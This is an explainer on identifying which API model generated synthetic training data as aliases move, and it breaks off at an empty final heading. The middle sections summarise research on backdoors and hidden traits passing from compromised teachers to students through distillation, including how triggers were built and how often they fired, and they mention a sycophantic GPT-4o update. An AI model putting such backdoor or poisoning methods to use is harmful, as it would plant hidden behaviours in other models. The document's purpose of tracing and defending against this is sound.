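# Identifying the exact teacher model behind synthetic data when API names and served models change

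## What it means to know which model generated a dataset

Developers often train a language model, called the student, on text written by another model, called the teacher. This text is called synthetic data. When the teacher belongs to another company, the developers use it through an API (application programming interface), a service that takes a request over the network and returns the model's answer. Each request includes an endpoint name, the string the caller uses to choose a model. That name is often the only information about the teacher in the finished dataset.

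According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI released the endpoint `chat-latest` on 28 May 2026 and updated the model behind it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. Suppose a team starts generating training rows through this endpoint on the release date and continues for six months, storing the endpoint name beside each row. Suppose also that OpenAI later announces that, while customers were using one version of the teacher model, someone had tampered with it or a fault had spoiled its answers. The team would then have to decide which rows to throw out.

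So at least four versions generated the team's rows, all under one name. If the 24 June version is the bad one and the team worked at a steady pace, that version generated 43 of the 184 days' worth of rows, or about 23% of the dataset. A search for the stored name returns the whole dataset. If the team had also stored the date of each call, it could sort most rows into the right period, but rows from the changeover days would be uncertain because the changelog gives only the date of each change.

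### Names and what stands behind them

`chat-latest` is an alias, an endpoint name that the provider can point to a different model over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of what providers disclose about changes to deployed models, counted ten documented releases behind DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat` in nineteen months. With only a moving alias, nobody can tie a run to a stable build of the model. A snapshot is a model release that the provider promises to keep fixed under one name. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalog of bad habits in software that calls language models, lists the use of a moving alias as a defect and recommends writing `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` instead of `gpt-4o`.

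A date in a model name suggests a fixed snapshot, but a name without a date may be either a snapshot or an alias whose model changes. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. OpenAI's pages *GPT-6 Astra* and *chat latest* both have a "Snapshots" heading with the same sentence about locking in a specific version. Each lists only one name under that heading, `gpt-6-astra` and `chat-latest` respectively, yet OpenAI says the model behind `chat-latest` changes. To interpret one of these names in an old dataset, a reader needs to know the provider's naming rule.

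The name refers to a checkpoint, one saved set of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Two services that load the same checkpoint can give different answers because the weights are only one part of the serving configuration. This configuration is everything that shapes an answer: the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider or the caller puts before the user's text), filters, sampling settings, software, hardware, and the routing that decides which machine takes a request. Abraham and Bucknall separate changes to the model itself, such as further training, from changes to the system around it, such as a new safety classifier, and from differences between the chatbot and the API. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds other parts, including caching and the low-level code that runs on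 the chips. Any of these can change while the endpoint still looks healthy by the usual measures of uptime and speed.

### When a name is enough

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) provides a formal vocabulary for this problem. The paper addresses safety evaluation, where an auditor may test a model under some name and, a month later, nobody can tell whether the name still refers to the same system. Its definitions also apply to datasets with little change.

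A resolution *r* maps an identifier *i* to one serving configuration, or to ⊥ if the identifier matches none. Since a hosted service can treat two requests for the same identifier differently, Ristea and Mavroudis write *r*(*i*; *c*), where *c* is the context of the request (its time, user, region, account type, and backend). The identifier *i* is stable over a set of contexts *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every *c* in *C*, and unstable if two contexts in *C* give materially different configurations.

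The same name can therefore be stable over one range of use and unstable over another. If the changelog is complete, `chat-latest` was stable with respect to the model over July 2026 but unstable over the summer. A dataset generated entirely in July would have a single teacher model despite the alias, although a later reader would need the dates to know this. A retired name that always returns an error also counts as stable, because ⊥ is a constant answer. To handle this case, Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim about a system *bound* if the name in it is stable over the contexts in which people will use the claim and also leads to an actual configuration. An unbound claim may be true of some system, but a later reader has no procedure for finding out which one.

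To find the affected rows, the team has to match the compromised version named in the provider's notice with the version recorded for each row of the dataset, so both must identify a specific version. Ordinary software security does this with CVE entries (public records of known vulnerabilities), which list the affected versions of a program so that users can compare them with the version they have installed. The comparison works because a published version of a program does not change. If the notice stated only that "`chat-latest` was compromised in July", the team would have to rely on dates, and if the dataset had no dates, the team could not use even a very exact notice.

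Let row *j* come from a request with the name *i*ⱼ in the context *c*ⱼ, and let *F* be the set of all configurations that have the fault. The team is looking for the rows for which *r*(*i*ⱼ; *c*ⱼ) is in *F*. A reader who has just the name can tell whether a row is affected only if every context in which the team used that name leads to a configuration in *F*, or every one leads to a configuration outside it.

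That requirement is weaker than full stability, and it has to be, because under a strict definition even a new graphics driver could create a new configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded dozens of different backend labels within two months under a single dated OpenAI name. Most such differences are unrelated to any given fault. When comparing two configurations to trace rows, it is useful to know whether one has the fault and the other doesn't, which depends on where the fault is.

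### The comparison with Git

Programmers met the same problem when naming versions of code. Git, which many of them use to store code, has three kinds of name that behave differently. A branch name refers to a line of development and moves forward each time somebody adds work to it. A tag usually marks one point in the history, such as a release, and stays there as work continues. A commit hash is a digest, a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from content and that changes if the content changes. Git identifies each stored object by the digest of its contents, so an altered object gets a different identifier.

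In Git terms, an alias behaves like a branch, a snapshot like a tag, and a digest of the weights file like a commit hash. Ristea and Mavroudis make the same distinction between a tag, which is stable by convention, and a commit hash, which is stable by construction. The convention can fail, because Git has a force option that lets people move a published tag after finding a mistake. Git's manual for tags includes a strong argument against doing this, since the result may be that "two people both have 'version X', but they actually have different 'X's".

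Git users have two protections here that API users lack. Git doesn't replace a tag they have already fetched unless they ask it to, and they can run a command that prints the hash the tag points to. The caller of a closed model has no copy of it and no such command, and so relies on the provider's promise that a snapshot has not changed. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model providers and found none that lets outsiders verify that the model answering an API call is the one in the published safety evaluation.

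Even a digest identifies only the bytes it was computed from, so a digest of the weights stays the same when the system prompt changes. Ristea and Mavroudis mention a parallel in ordinary software, where the same source code produces a different program if the compiler or supporting libraries differ. A digest also doesn't show whether the file it identifies produced a particular row. Attestation, a signed statement from protected hardware about what it loaded, is meant to fill that gap.

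### Three kinds of compromise

**Poisoned weights.** The fault may lie in the checkpoint, either because an attacker planted bad examples in the teacher's training data or because training went wrong. The second happened with GPT-4o in April 2025, when ChatGPT users noticed that the model had become unusually agreeable. As Ristea and Mavroudis recount, OpenAI attributed this to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and withdrew the update within four days. The label remained GPT-4o throughout. For tracing, it doesn't matter whether anyone intended the fault. The set *F* contains every configuration that includes the bad checkpoint, whatever the system prompt and whoever runs the servers. The team therefore needs to identify the weights by their digest or, failing that, by a snapshot name under which the provider keeps the weights fixed.

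Searching for one snapshot name can miss rows from the same checkpoint, because its name varies between services. Anthropic writes the same release as `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` on its own API and `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001` on Google Cloud, uses a third form on Amazon Bedrock, and has also accepted a short alias. A team that bought answers from several of these services has one checkpoint listed under several names, and needs to combine them before counting the rows that checkpoint generated.

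With a **tampered wrapper**, the original weights are sound, but somebody may have altered what surrounds them: the system prompt, the chat template (the pattern that turns a conversation into the single text the model reads), or an adapter (a small set of extra weights loaded on top of the checkpoint). The digest of the original weights matches in all these cases, so relying on it would give the team false confidence.

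The closest documented example involves a chatbot rather than training data. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tracked the scores that xAI's Grok 4 gave on a prompt testing whether it would endorse ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the web in October 2025, the scores ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. Two weeks later, with no documented version change, they ranged from 70 to 75. Through the API, the mean was 24.8 both times. In early November, Elon Musk reposted a message citing sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts, but xAI published nothing official. The system prompt is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed cause. Whatever the cause, a later reader of a dataset labelled "Grok 4" would also need to know each row's date and whether it came from the website or the API.

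If the prompt was the cause, a record of the checkpoint would not help either, because rows from before and after the change would share the same checkpoint. Identifying a tampered wrapper requires digests of the prompt, the template and the adapter, as well as the weights. A team that runs an open model on its own machines can compute all of these. A customer of a closed API can compute a digest only of the instructions it sends, and has to rely on the provider for the rest.

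**A serving fault** can spoil some of a model's answers even when the weights and the wrapper are as the provider intended. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI announced that it had fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images. It advised customers whose requests included images to rerun their evaluations and retry the affected work. A team that had used GPT-6 Sol before the fix to caption photographs and write arithmetic problems would have reason to distrust the captions, but nothing in the notice would give it reason to distrust the arithmetic. Both sets of rows would have the same model name and dates, so the record must also show which requests included an image.

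The image bug is a fairly easy case because the customer knows which requests contained images. If a fault affects one group of machines, and the provider's router sends a tenth of the traffic there, the customer may have no way to tell which requests were affected. The team then needs an identifier for each request that the provider can match with its own logs. A snapshot name is not meant to be this specific. Anthropic promises that the weights under a model ID stay fixed, but states on the same page that the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can change, occasionally with small effects on behavior.

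### What the record has to settle

A dataset can be well documented in most respects and still lack a record of exactly what generated it. In *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, Chang and Zhu (2026) audited a private pipeline that produces synthetic Japanese speech modeled on handovers between care workers. They reviewed 113 recordings, about 90 minutes of audio. Each recording had its own identifier and a linked transcript, and the training sets drawn from the pipeline had fixed versions. Even so, Chang and Zhu could not identify exactly what had produced a given recording. The pipeline had stored the names of the generating models as floating aliases, no recording carried the version of the speech software or code that produced it, and one prompt for a checking model had no version number.

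They also argue that no later analysis can make up for this. Two histories can end in the same stored files: in one, a source produced a training item, and in the other, a different source produced the identical item and somebody later attached the first source's label. Any method that uses only the files receives the same input in both cases and must return the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. The team with six months of `chat-latest` is in a similar position. Either the compromised version or a sound one could have written a given row, and the stored name would be the same. Evidence from outside the dataset, such as a provider's changelog, may rule out one of the histories, provided that the record contains something to link to it, even if only a date.

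If the team misses affected rows, they stay in the student's training data, and if it removes too many, it loses sound data, as much as three quarters of the dataset on the figures above. What must a record contain so that a later reader can identify exactly the rows that one compromised version wrote?

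## What a student can inherit from a compromised teacher

Students have acquired traits from their teachers through rows that contained no sign of those traits. If a teacher had poisoned weights or a tampered wrapper, reading through its rows and removing the bad ones can therefore fail completely, and a team may still need to find out which version produced them. Filtering can work without that information when a serving fault leaves visible damage, such as a wrong caption under a photograph.

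### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment with open models. In a system prompt, they told the teacher that it loved cats, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned (trained further) a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the sentence about cats, and asked this student 50 questions about the trait, 100 times each. For several animals, the student named the one in the teacher's prompt far more often than the original model did. This teacher differed from the public model only in its system prompt, so it is a case of a tampered wrapper.

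The effect can be large. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports training a student on one million number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was again given a prompt about loving cats. The student started from the same model and named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings.

Anyone inspecting that dataset would see only lists of numbers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's answers with a random draw that matched those frequencies. Students trained on these artificial lists still showed 40 to 92% of the original effect in Pythia-160M, a small research model, and 5 to 36% in the larger OLMo-1B models. Frequencies can't be the full explanation, since *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic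 Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work in which shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect. But where frequencies do carry the preference, no single row contains it, so a reviewer could notice it only by comparing the whole dataset with numbers from an uncompromised version of the same teacher, and would have to know which version that was.

Skills can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a preference for an animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B teacher to count letters in a string of words. They then collected its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, after removing prompts and answers that mentioned counting letters or spelling. A student trained on these answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student scored 26.6%; its training data differed only in that the untouched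 model had answered the prompts. With a different set of weights trained in both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%.

Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a dependable channel. In their experiments, the effect appeared with LoRA, which trains a small adapter, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It was strongest with medium-sized adapters. It also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained with Qwen's default prompt on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues dispute the dependence on LoRA because they found transfer in Pythia-160M when training all the weights.

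The effect's sensitivity to prompts makes it less reliable for an attacker, but doesn't help the team much, because a student that shows nothing unusual in a test may still show the trait under the system prompt used in training.

### How much a shared base model matters

Developers usually make a chat model by further training a base model, and a teacher and student may share the same base. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Cloud's group found that a preference for owls passed between models derived from the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The proposed explanation is that, if both models start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's moved. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* goes further and argues that the transfer requires shared starting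 weights.

Tang and colleagues tested this with families of small models that differ in known ways. They compared each student's probability of naming the target animal with that of control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students that beat every control and, for those students only, the gain in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
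|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Shared starting weights are not necessary, but they make a very large difference. The medians overstate the gains for unrelated pairs because they leave out the four in five students that did not beat every control. Still, the last column gives reason for caution, since a few unrelated pairs showed large gains. Results from bigger models fit the same pattern. After training on the million Qwen sequences described above, a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000.

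Two models can also share a base without being the same release. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with OLMo-3-7B-Think, two variants from one family. For each trait, the experimenters extracted a direction in one variant's internal activity and checked whether adding it helped predict number lists that the other variant had written under the trait's influence. It helped, though less than for a variant's own lists, and the same test across families failed. This evidence is indirect because no student was trained on the other variant's numbers, but it suggests that the team should look at the family as well as the release.

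A student and teacher can easily share a base model by accident. This happens when a customer generates synthetic data with a provider's model and then fine-tunes that model through the same provider. Nief and colleagues note that the original experiments worked reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

Having a different base model from the teacher protects a student less when the training data is prose, as most synthetic data is. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites two relevant studies. In the first, by Draganov and colleagues, traits passed between model families through natural-language text. In the second, by Shah and colleagues, prose transmitted influence to a different model more readily than numbers did. The team could therefore use the base model to decide which students to examine first, but could not clear a student only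 because its base differed from the teacher's.

### Text against token probabilities

A student can learn from its teacher's text or from the probabilities behind that text, and the two methods leave very different traces. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An ordinary synthetic dataset contains only the tokens the teacher produced. In logit distillation, the student learns from the probabilities. This requires more access than a text-only API gives, so it is most common with open models.

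*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes the two training targets. Let *c* be the text so far, *t*(*a* | *c*) the teacher's probability for the next token *a*, and *s*(*a* | *c*) the student's. Training on text minimizes −log *s*(*y* | *c*), where *y* is the token the teacher wrote. Logit distillation minimizes −Σ *t*(*a* | *c*) log *s*(*a* | *c*), summed over all tokens *a*.

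Suppose a compromised teacher gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.1% on ordinary prompts, while an uncompromised version gives it a probability near zero. A dataset of 3,000 answers would contain about three such refusals, which a reviewer might take for noise. With logit distillation, the student would be trained to match the 0.1% probability on every prompt.

This difference matters most for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a certain word or phrase, called the trigger. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) first tested six published backdoors in Llama 2 models. Even with logit distillation, the students showed the hidden behavior on fewer than 6% of triggered prompts. De Muri and colleagues attribute this to rare trigger words, which almost never occurred in the training prompts, so the students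 had nothing to learn from.

They then built triggers from words that are each common but seldom occur together. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the student Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, again with logit distillation. One backdoor made the teacher comply with harmful requests, and the other made it answer in French. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the hidden behavior, and the false trigger rate is the share of untriggered prompts that do. The table shows both rates for a trigger chosen to suit Alpaca, a public set of general instructions.

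| Model and training prompts | Harmful answers: false trigger / attack success | French answers: false trigger / attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 3.1% / 99.0% | 4.4% / 92.1% |
| Student, Alpaca (general) | 1.9% / 23.9% | 1.9% / 62.8% |
| Student, ShareGPT (conversations) | 2.2% / 7.8% | 3.5% / 13.4% |
| Student, CodeAlpaca (programming) | 2.3% / 8.9% | 1.9% / 50.2% |
| Student, OpenMathInstruct2 (math) | 15.8% / 24.0% | 0.2% / 10.6% |

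For comparison, students of a sound teacher complied with about 10% of harmful requests without any trigger, and with 20% after training on the math prompts. Against that baseline, the backdoor made little difference in students trained on conversations, programming or math. It clearly passed to the student trained on Alpaca. Without the trigger, that student looked safer than the sound teacher's student, so a routine safety test would have favored the compromised one. When De Muri and colleagues chose triggers to suit three of the datasets together, attack success on ShareGPT rose to 59.9%.

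The French backdoor transferred from a Llama 2 teacher to a Mistral student despite their different base models, working on 68.6% of triggered prompts with a false trigger rate of 3.3%. The harmful behavior also transferred, but it no longer depended on the trigger. The Mistral student complied about as often without the trigger (21.1%) as with it (20.7%).

### The same teachers through both channels

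*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) directly compared text with token probabilities as training data for students. The teachers and students were small Qwen and Gemma models, and each student was the same size as its teacher or smaller. Some teachers had trained on questions from a benchmark (a standard test), and others had a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a trigger. Each student learned from 3,000 examples, which were either number lists or answers to general questions, given as text or as token probabilities.

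The effects of the teacher's benchmark training passed to students through the text it generated. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions, the students' average score rose from 26.25% to 29.42% after training on number lists and to 31.06% after training on ordinary answers. Part of this gain did not come from the benchmark training, since number lists from a teacher without it also raised the smallest Qwen student's score, from 26.26% to 28.28%. Lists from the benchmark-trained teacher raised it to 29.80%, but the difference between the two teachers is small enough to be chance. The evidence from ARC-Challenge, another science test, is stronger. The same student scored 56.31% after training on lists from the benchmark-trained teacher and 47.44% after training on lists from the other.

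The refusal backdoor gave different results. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered prompts. Students trained on text refused 1.72% on average, slightly less than the 2.19% of models with no such training. Students trained on probabilities averaged 20.47%, and one Gemma student reached 85.5%. Mansurov and colleagues attribute the contrast to how often the teacher's altered behavior appears. Benchmark training slightly changes the teacher's output on many prompts, whereas a backdoor may leave the text unchanged until the trigger appears.

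A search for the teacher's stock refusal sentence would have missed all of this. The students that had inherited the backdoor refused with different wording, so the exact-match rate was 0.0% for all of them, including the student at 85.5%.

Text may still transmit backdoors, since most of these results come from a single training run with 3,000 examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student that learned from the teacher's number lists did the same on 23.5% of such prompts and on none with male names. That student's training used the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each step, but they also report that a version of this backdoor passed through sampled text alone. That transfer used 4.5 million number sequences, 1,500 times as many examples as Mansurov's group used. Text may carry a signal so faint that a student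 can learn it only from a very large dataset.

### When the student writes the text

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies only probabilities for the tokens in it. None of the training text comes from the teacher, so inspecting that text can reveal little about the teacher's condition. Tang and colleagues found that animal preferences pass from teacher to student this way too, even after they screened the prompts and the student's text for words about the animal.

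In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested on-policy distillation from Qwen2.5 teachers backdoored to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. When 3% of the training prompts included the trigger, attack success reached about 67% in a 3-billion-parameter student and 50% in a 7-billion-parameter one, each with a teacher of the same size. It stayed near zero when the teacher was larger than the student, but with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student, it rose to about 81% when training was extended from eight passes through the data to sixteen. On harmful requests without the trigger, the students became safer than before training.

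Song and Zheng caution that this attack combined a compromised teacher with poisoned prompts, so it does not show that backdoors arise under clean supervision. *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) reports transfer with an extremely small but nonzero share of trigger prompts. This caution does not apply to ordinary logit distillation, where De Muri's group used unpoisoned public prompt sets. For the team, this means the source of the prompts matters as well as the teacher.

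### What the record needs to include

The lineage record, which stores how each row was produced, has to identify the checkpoint, because clean-looking answers from two versions can train measurably different students. It should also include the system prompt, since a sentence about cats in it was enough to make a sound checkpoint a biased teacher.

The record should also name the base model of the teacher and of every student trained on the rows. A model's brand may not reveal its base. DeepSeek, for example, released smaller Qwen and Llama models that it had trained on R1's reasoning. If a provider doesn't disclose the base, the record should list it as unknown, and the team should allow for the possibility that the teacher and student share a base.

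Finally, the record has to state whether the student learned from text or from token probabilities and, if from probabilities, how many tokens they covered at each step. The dataset often won't contain this information, because a training program can request the probabilities as it runs and never save them. The record of the training run therefore needs its own entry for the teacher that supplied them. Without that entry, a team that used on-policy distillation could search its data for rows written by the compromised version, find none, and keep a student that had learned from it at every step.

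## Finding out which model an endpoint name pointed to

A team that stored an endpoint name and a date with each row can often work out later which model answered. It has to find out what kind of name it used, collect the provider's dated announcements about that name, and build a table from them. Each line of the table gives the service, the name, the target (the model the name led to), and the start and end of the period in which it led there. The table is the resolution *r*(*i*; *c*) written out by hand, with the context *c* reduced to a service and a date. A snapshot takes only one line, while an alias takes a new line whenever the provider moves it, so `deepseek-chat` would take about ten.

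### What kind of name it is

The spelling of a name is a poor guide to how it behaves. Dateless Claude names, for example, are of two kinds, because Anthropic changed its convention with the Claude 4.6 generation. A dateless name from that generation or later, such as `claude-opus-5`, takes one line in the table. An older one, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5`, takes one line for each dated snapshot of that model that Anthropic has released.

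Prefixes and suffixes can also mislead, because some don't indicate a different model. On Amazon Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.6 has the suffix `-v1` and Claude Sonnet 4.6 doesn't, only because Anthropic dropped the suffix between the two releases. A prefix such as `global.` or `us.` means Amazon may serve the request from more than one region.

Many of OpenAI's dateless model names are aliases. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models and models due for retirement, pairs `gpt-4` with `gpt-4-0613`, `o1` with `o1-2024-12-17` and `gpt-3.5-turbo` with `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125`. These pairs show which model each alias pointed to around 22 April 2026, when OpenAI announced their retirement, but not which model it pointed to earlier. An alias can also point to another dateless name, as `gpt-5.6` does to `gpt-5.6-sol`.

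OpenAI lists no dated snapshot for GPT-6 Astra, and its changelog introduces GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra without mentioning dated names. For now, each of these names can have a single line starting on its release date, with a note that the entry relies on OpenAI's description. The team would have to revise a name's line if OpenAI later released a dated version of the model and pointed the short name to it, as it did with `gpt-realtime-mini` in January 2026.

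Google sorts the names on its Gemini API into four kinds. A stable name points to a specific model, which "usually" doesn't change. A preview name points to a model that Google may withdraw with at least two weeks' notice. A "latest" name is an alias for the newest release of one variant, such as Flash. Google promises neither stability nor availability for an experimental name. These were the rules as of September 2025, and older names may not follow them.

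Google Cloud also sells Google's models through Vertex AI, where different rules apply. The Vertex AI *model versions* page includes "auto-updated" aliases, which switch to each new stable version when it comes out. In May 2026, the page listed `gemini-2.0-flash` as one of these aliases, pointing to `gemini-2.0-flash-001`. A reader who knew only the Gemini API's four categories would probably have taken `gemini-2.0-flash` for a fixed release.

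### What the announcements contain

The most useful announcements identify both the old and new models behind a name. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI moved five dateless names for audio and video models to newer snapshots, and listed the old snapshots by name for customers who wanted to keep using them. Google's changelog for the Gemini API gives only the new model, but the old one can usually be inferred from the previous entry. OpenAI's changelog often identifies neither model when a chat alias moves. The table lists moves that the two companies announced in 2026.

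| Date | Name | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January | `gpt-realtime-mini`, `gpt-audio-mini` | Snapshots dated 2025-10-06 | Snapshots dated 2025-12-15 |
| 13 January | `gpt-4o-mini-tts`, `gpt-4o-mini-transcribe` | Snapshots dated 2025-03-20 | Snapshots dated 2025-12-15 |
| 13 January | `sora-2` | `sora-2-2025-10-06` | `sora-2-2025-12-08` |
| 21 January | `gemini-pro-latest` | Not named | `gemini-3-pro-preview` |
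| 21 January | `gemini-flash-latest` | Not named | `gemini-3-flash-preview` |
| 10 February | `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` | Not named | Not named |
| 16 March | `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` | A GPT-5.3 Instant snapshot | Not named |
| 19 May | `gemini-flash-latest` | `gemini-3-flash-preview` | `gemini-3.5-flash` |
| 24 June, 6 August, 7 October | `chat-latest` | Not named | Not named |

OpenAI's changelog announces the release of `chat-latest` twice, on 5 May and 28 May 2026, in almost the same words. The name therefore existed three weeks before the team in the earlier example began using it, and the 28 May entry may mark a new model or just repeat the notice. The description also changes. Until June, the name pointed to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and from 6 August to the latest model available to paying ChatGPT users. The team can fill in the start and end dates, but has to invent labels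 for the target, such as "`chat-latest` from 24 June". These labels are enough if OpenAI later announces a fault by date. If OpenAI identifies the fault by ChatGPT model name, the team will also need a history of which models ChatGPT was using.

A name containing "latest" may no longer be updated to point to newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* page describes `gpt-5-chat-latest` as pointing to the GPT-5 snapshot "previously used in ChatGPT". ChatGPT had since switched to newer models, so anyone who took "latest" literally would wrongly attribute data generated under that name to those models.

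An alias also doesn't always move to a new model on the day the model is released. OpenAI released the new audio snapshots on 15 December 2025 and moved the dateless names to them 29 days later. Google released `gemini-3-flash-preview` on 17 December and moved `gemini-flash-latest` to it after 35 days, but in May it released `gemini-3.5-flash` and moved the alias on the same day.

Advance notices from the provider may give a team other evidence of which model a name pointed to. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialized variants such as the chat models, and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. These periods apply only to retirement, and on the same page OpenAI doesn't promise any notice before it points an alias to a different model. Google does promise two weeks' notice before it changes the model behind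 a "latest" alias, but it sends that notice by email. The team should keep the email with the dataset because later readers can't look it up.

Billing records can also help identify the model. In *Inconsistent Model Name*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer called `gemini-flash-latest` but found `gemini-2.5-flash` on the dashboard. A reply explained that Google bills for the specific model behind the alias, and that this model also appears in the logs.

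A provider can edit its changelog later, so the team should save a dated copy when it finishes generating the data. If it didn't, someone else may have saved one. For example, Tech Dev Notes (2026) republished Google's changelog on 26 June 2026, and its notices about retiring image and video models match those on Google's own page four months later.

### Retired names that keep working

When OpenAI shuts down a model, customers can no longer reach it. On Vertex AI, a request for a retired model typically returns an error. In both cases, the name's last line in the table ends when the model is retired, and a dataset row with that name and a later date is a sign that something is wrong with the record. On the Gemini API, Google has often redirected requests for the old name to another model instead, so the customer's program keeps running and writing the old name into the dataset.

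Even a name with a date in it can be redirected to a different model. Google released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` on 4 April 2025. On 6 May it announced that this name would automatically point to a newer preview, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`, and on 26 June it redirected both names to the stable `gemini-2.5-pro`. A dataset labelled `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` could therefore contain rows from any of these three models, though most readers would assume the label refers to only one.

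A retirement notice may not reveal that a redirect is coming. On 26 February 2026, Google announced that it would shut down `gemini-3-pro-preview` on 9 March. The announcement did not mention a redirect, but the entry for 9 March records the shutdown and adds that the name now points to `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`. A team that had read only the February notice would expect its requests to fail after 9 March, and might take their success as evidence that the old model was still running.

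Google has since done the same with stable names. On 8 October 2026, it began routing requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`, and requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` to `gemini-3.6-flash`. The name `gemini-3.7-flash` had pointed to its own model for only 56 days. Redirects don't always lead to the newest model, since 3.8 Flash was already available when Google redirected `gemini-3.5-flash` to 3.6 Flash. Google also doesn't redirect every retired name. When it shut down the Gemini 2.0 Flash models on 1 June, it named replacement models but announced no redirect.

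If Google announced a fault in Gemini 3.8 Flash, the affected rows would include those labelled `gemini-3.7-flash` from 8 October on, because of the redirect. To find all of them, the team should look up the faulty model in the target column, collect every name that pointed to it, and search for each name within the dates when it did.

The lookup sometimes takes two steps. `gemini-pro-latest` moved to `gemini-3-pro-preview` in January, and that name led to `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` from 9 March. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that Google moved the alias on 6 March, but Google's changelog has no such entry. Both accounts give the same model from 9 March onward, so the disagreement affects only three days of rows.

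### An example with three models

Suppose a team generated 1,000 rows a day through `gemini-flash-latest` on the Gemini API from 1 January to 30 June 2026, and stored the name and date with each row. Google's changelog shows that the name switched to a new model on 21 January and again on 19 May, so the 181,000 rows came from three models.

| Target of `gemini-flash-latest` | First day | Last day | Rows in the dataset |
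|---|---|---|---|
| `gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025` | 25 September 2025 | 20 January 2026 | 20,000 |
| `gemini-3-flash-preview` | 21 January 2026 | 18 May 2026 | 118,000 |
| `gemini-3.5-flash` | 19 May 2026 | After 30 June 2026 | 43,000 |

The January entry doesn't name the model the alias pointed to before the switch, so that has to come from the launch announcement. *Continuing to bring you our latest models* (Basu Mallick, Lall and colleagues, 2025) introduced the alias on 25 September 2025 as a way to reach that day's new Flash preview. The changelog lists no change to the alias between then and January, and Google kept the September preview running until 17 February, so the alias could have pointed to it until the switch. The customer's bill for 2.5 Flash fits this, but would fit equally well if the alias had pointed to the stable `gemini-2.5-flash`. The first target is therefore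 well supported, though less firmly than the other two, which Google names.

There is also decent evidence that the team hasn't missed a change in which model the alias pointed to. There is no other entry, and Google's rule is that the alias changes with each new release of its variant. Between January and June, `gemini-3.5-flash` was the only new general-purpose Flash model. The other Flash releases were for separate uses such as speech and images, or belonged to Flash-Lite, which has its own alias.

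With this table, the team would lose about 65% of its dataset if `gemini-3-flash-preview` were faulty, and about 11% if the September preview were.

### The days around a switch

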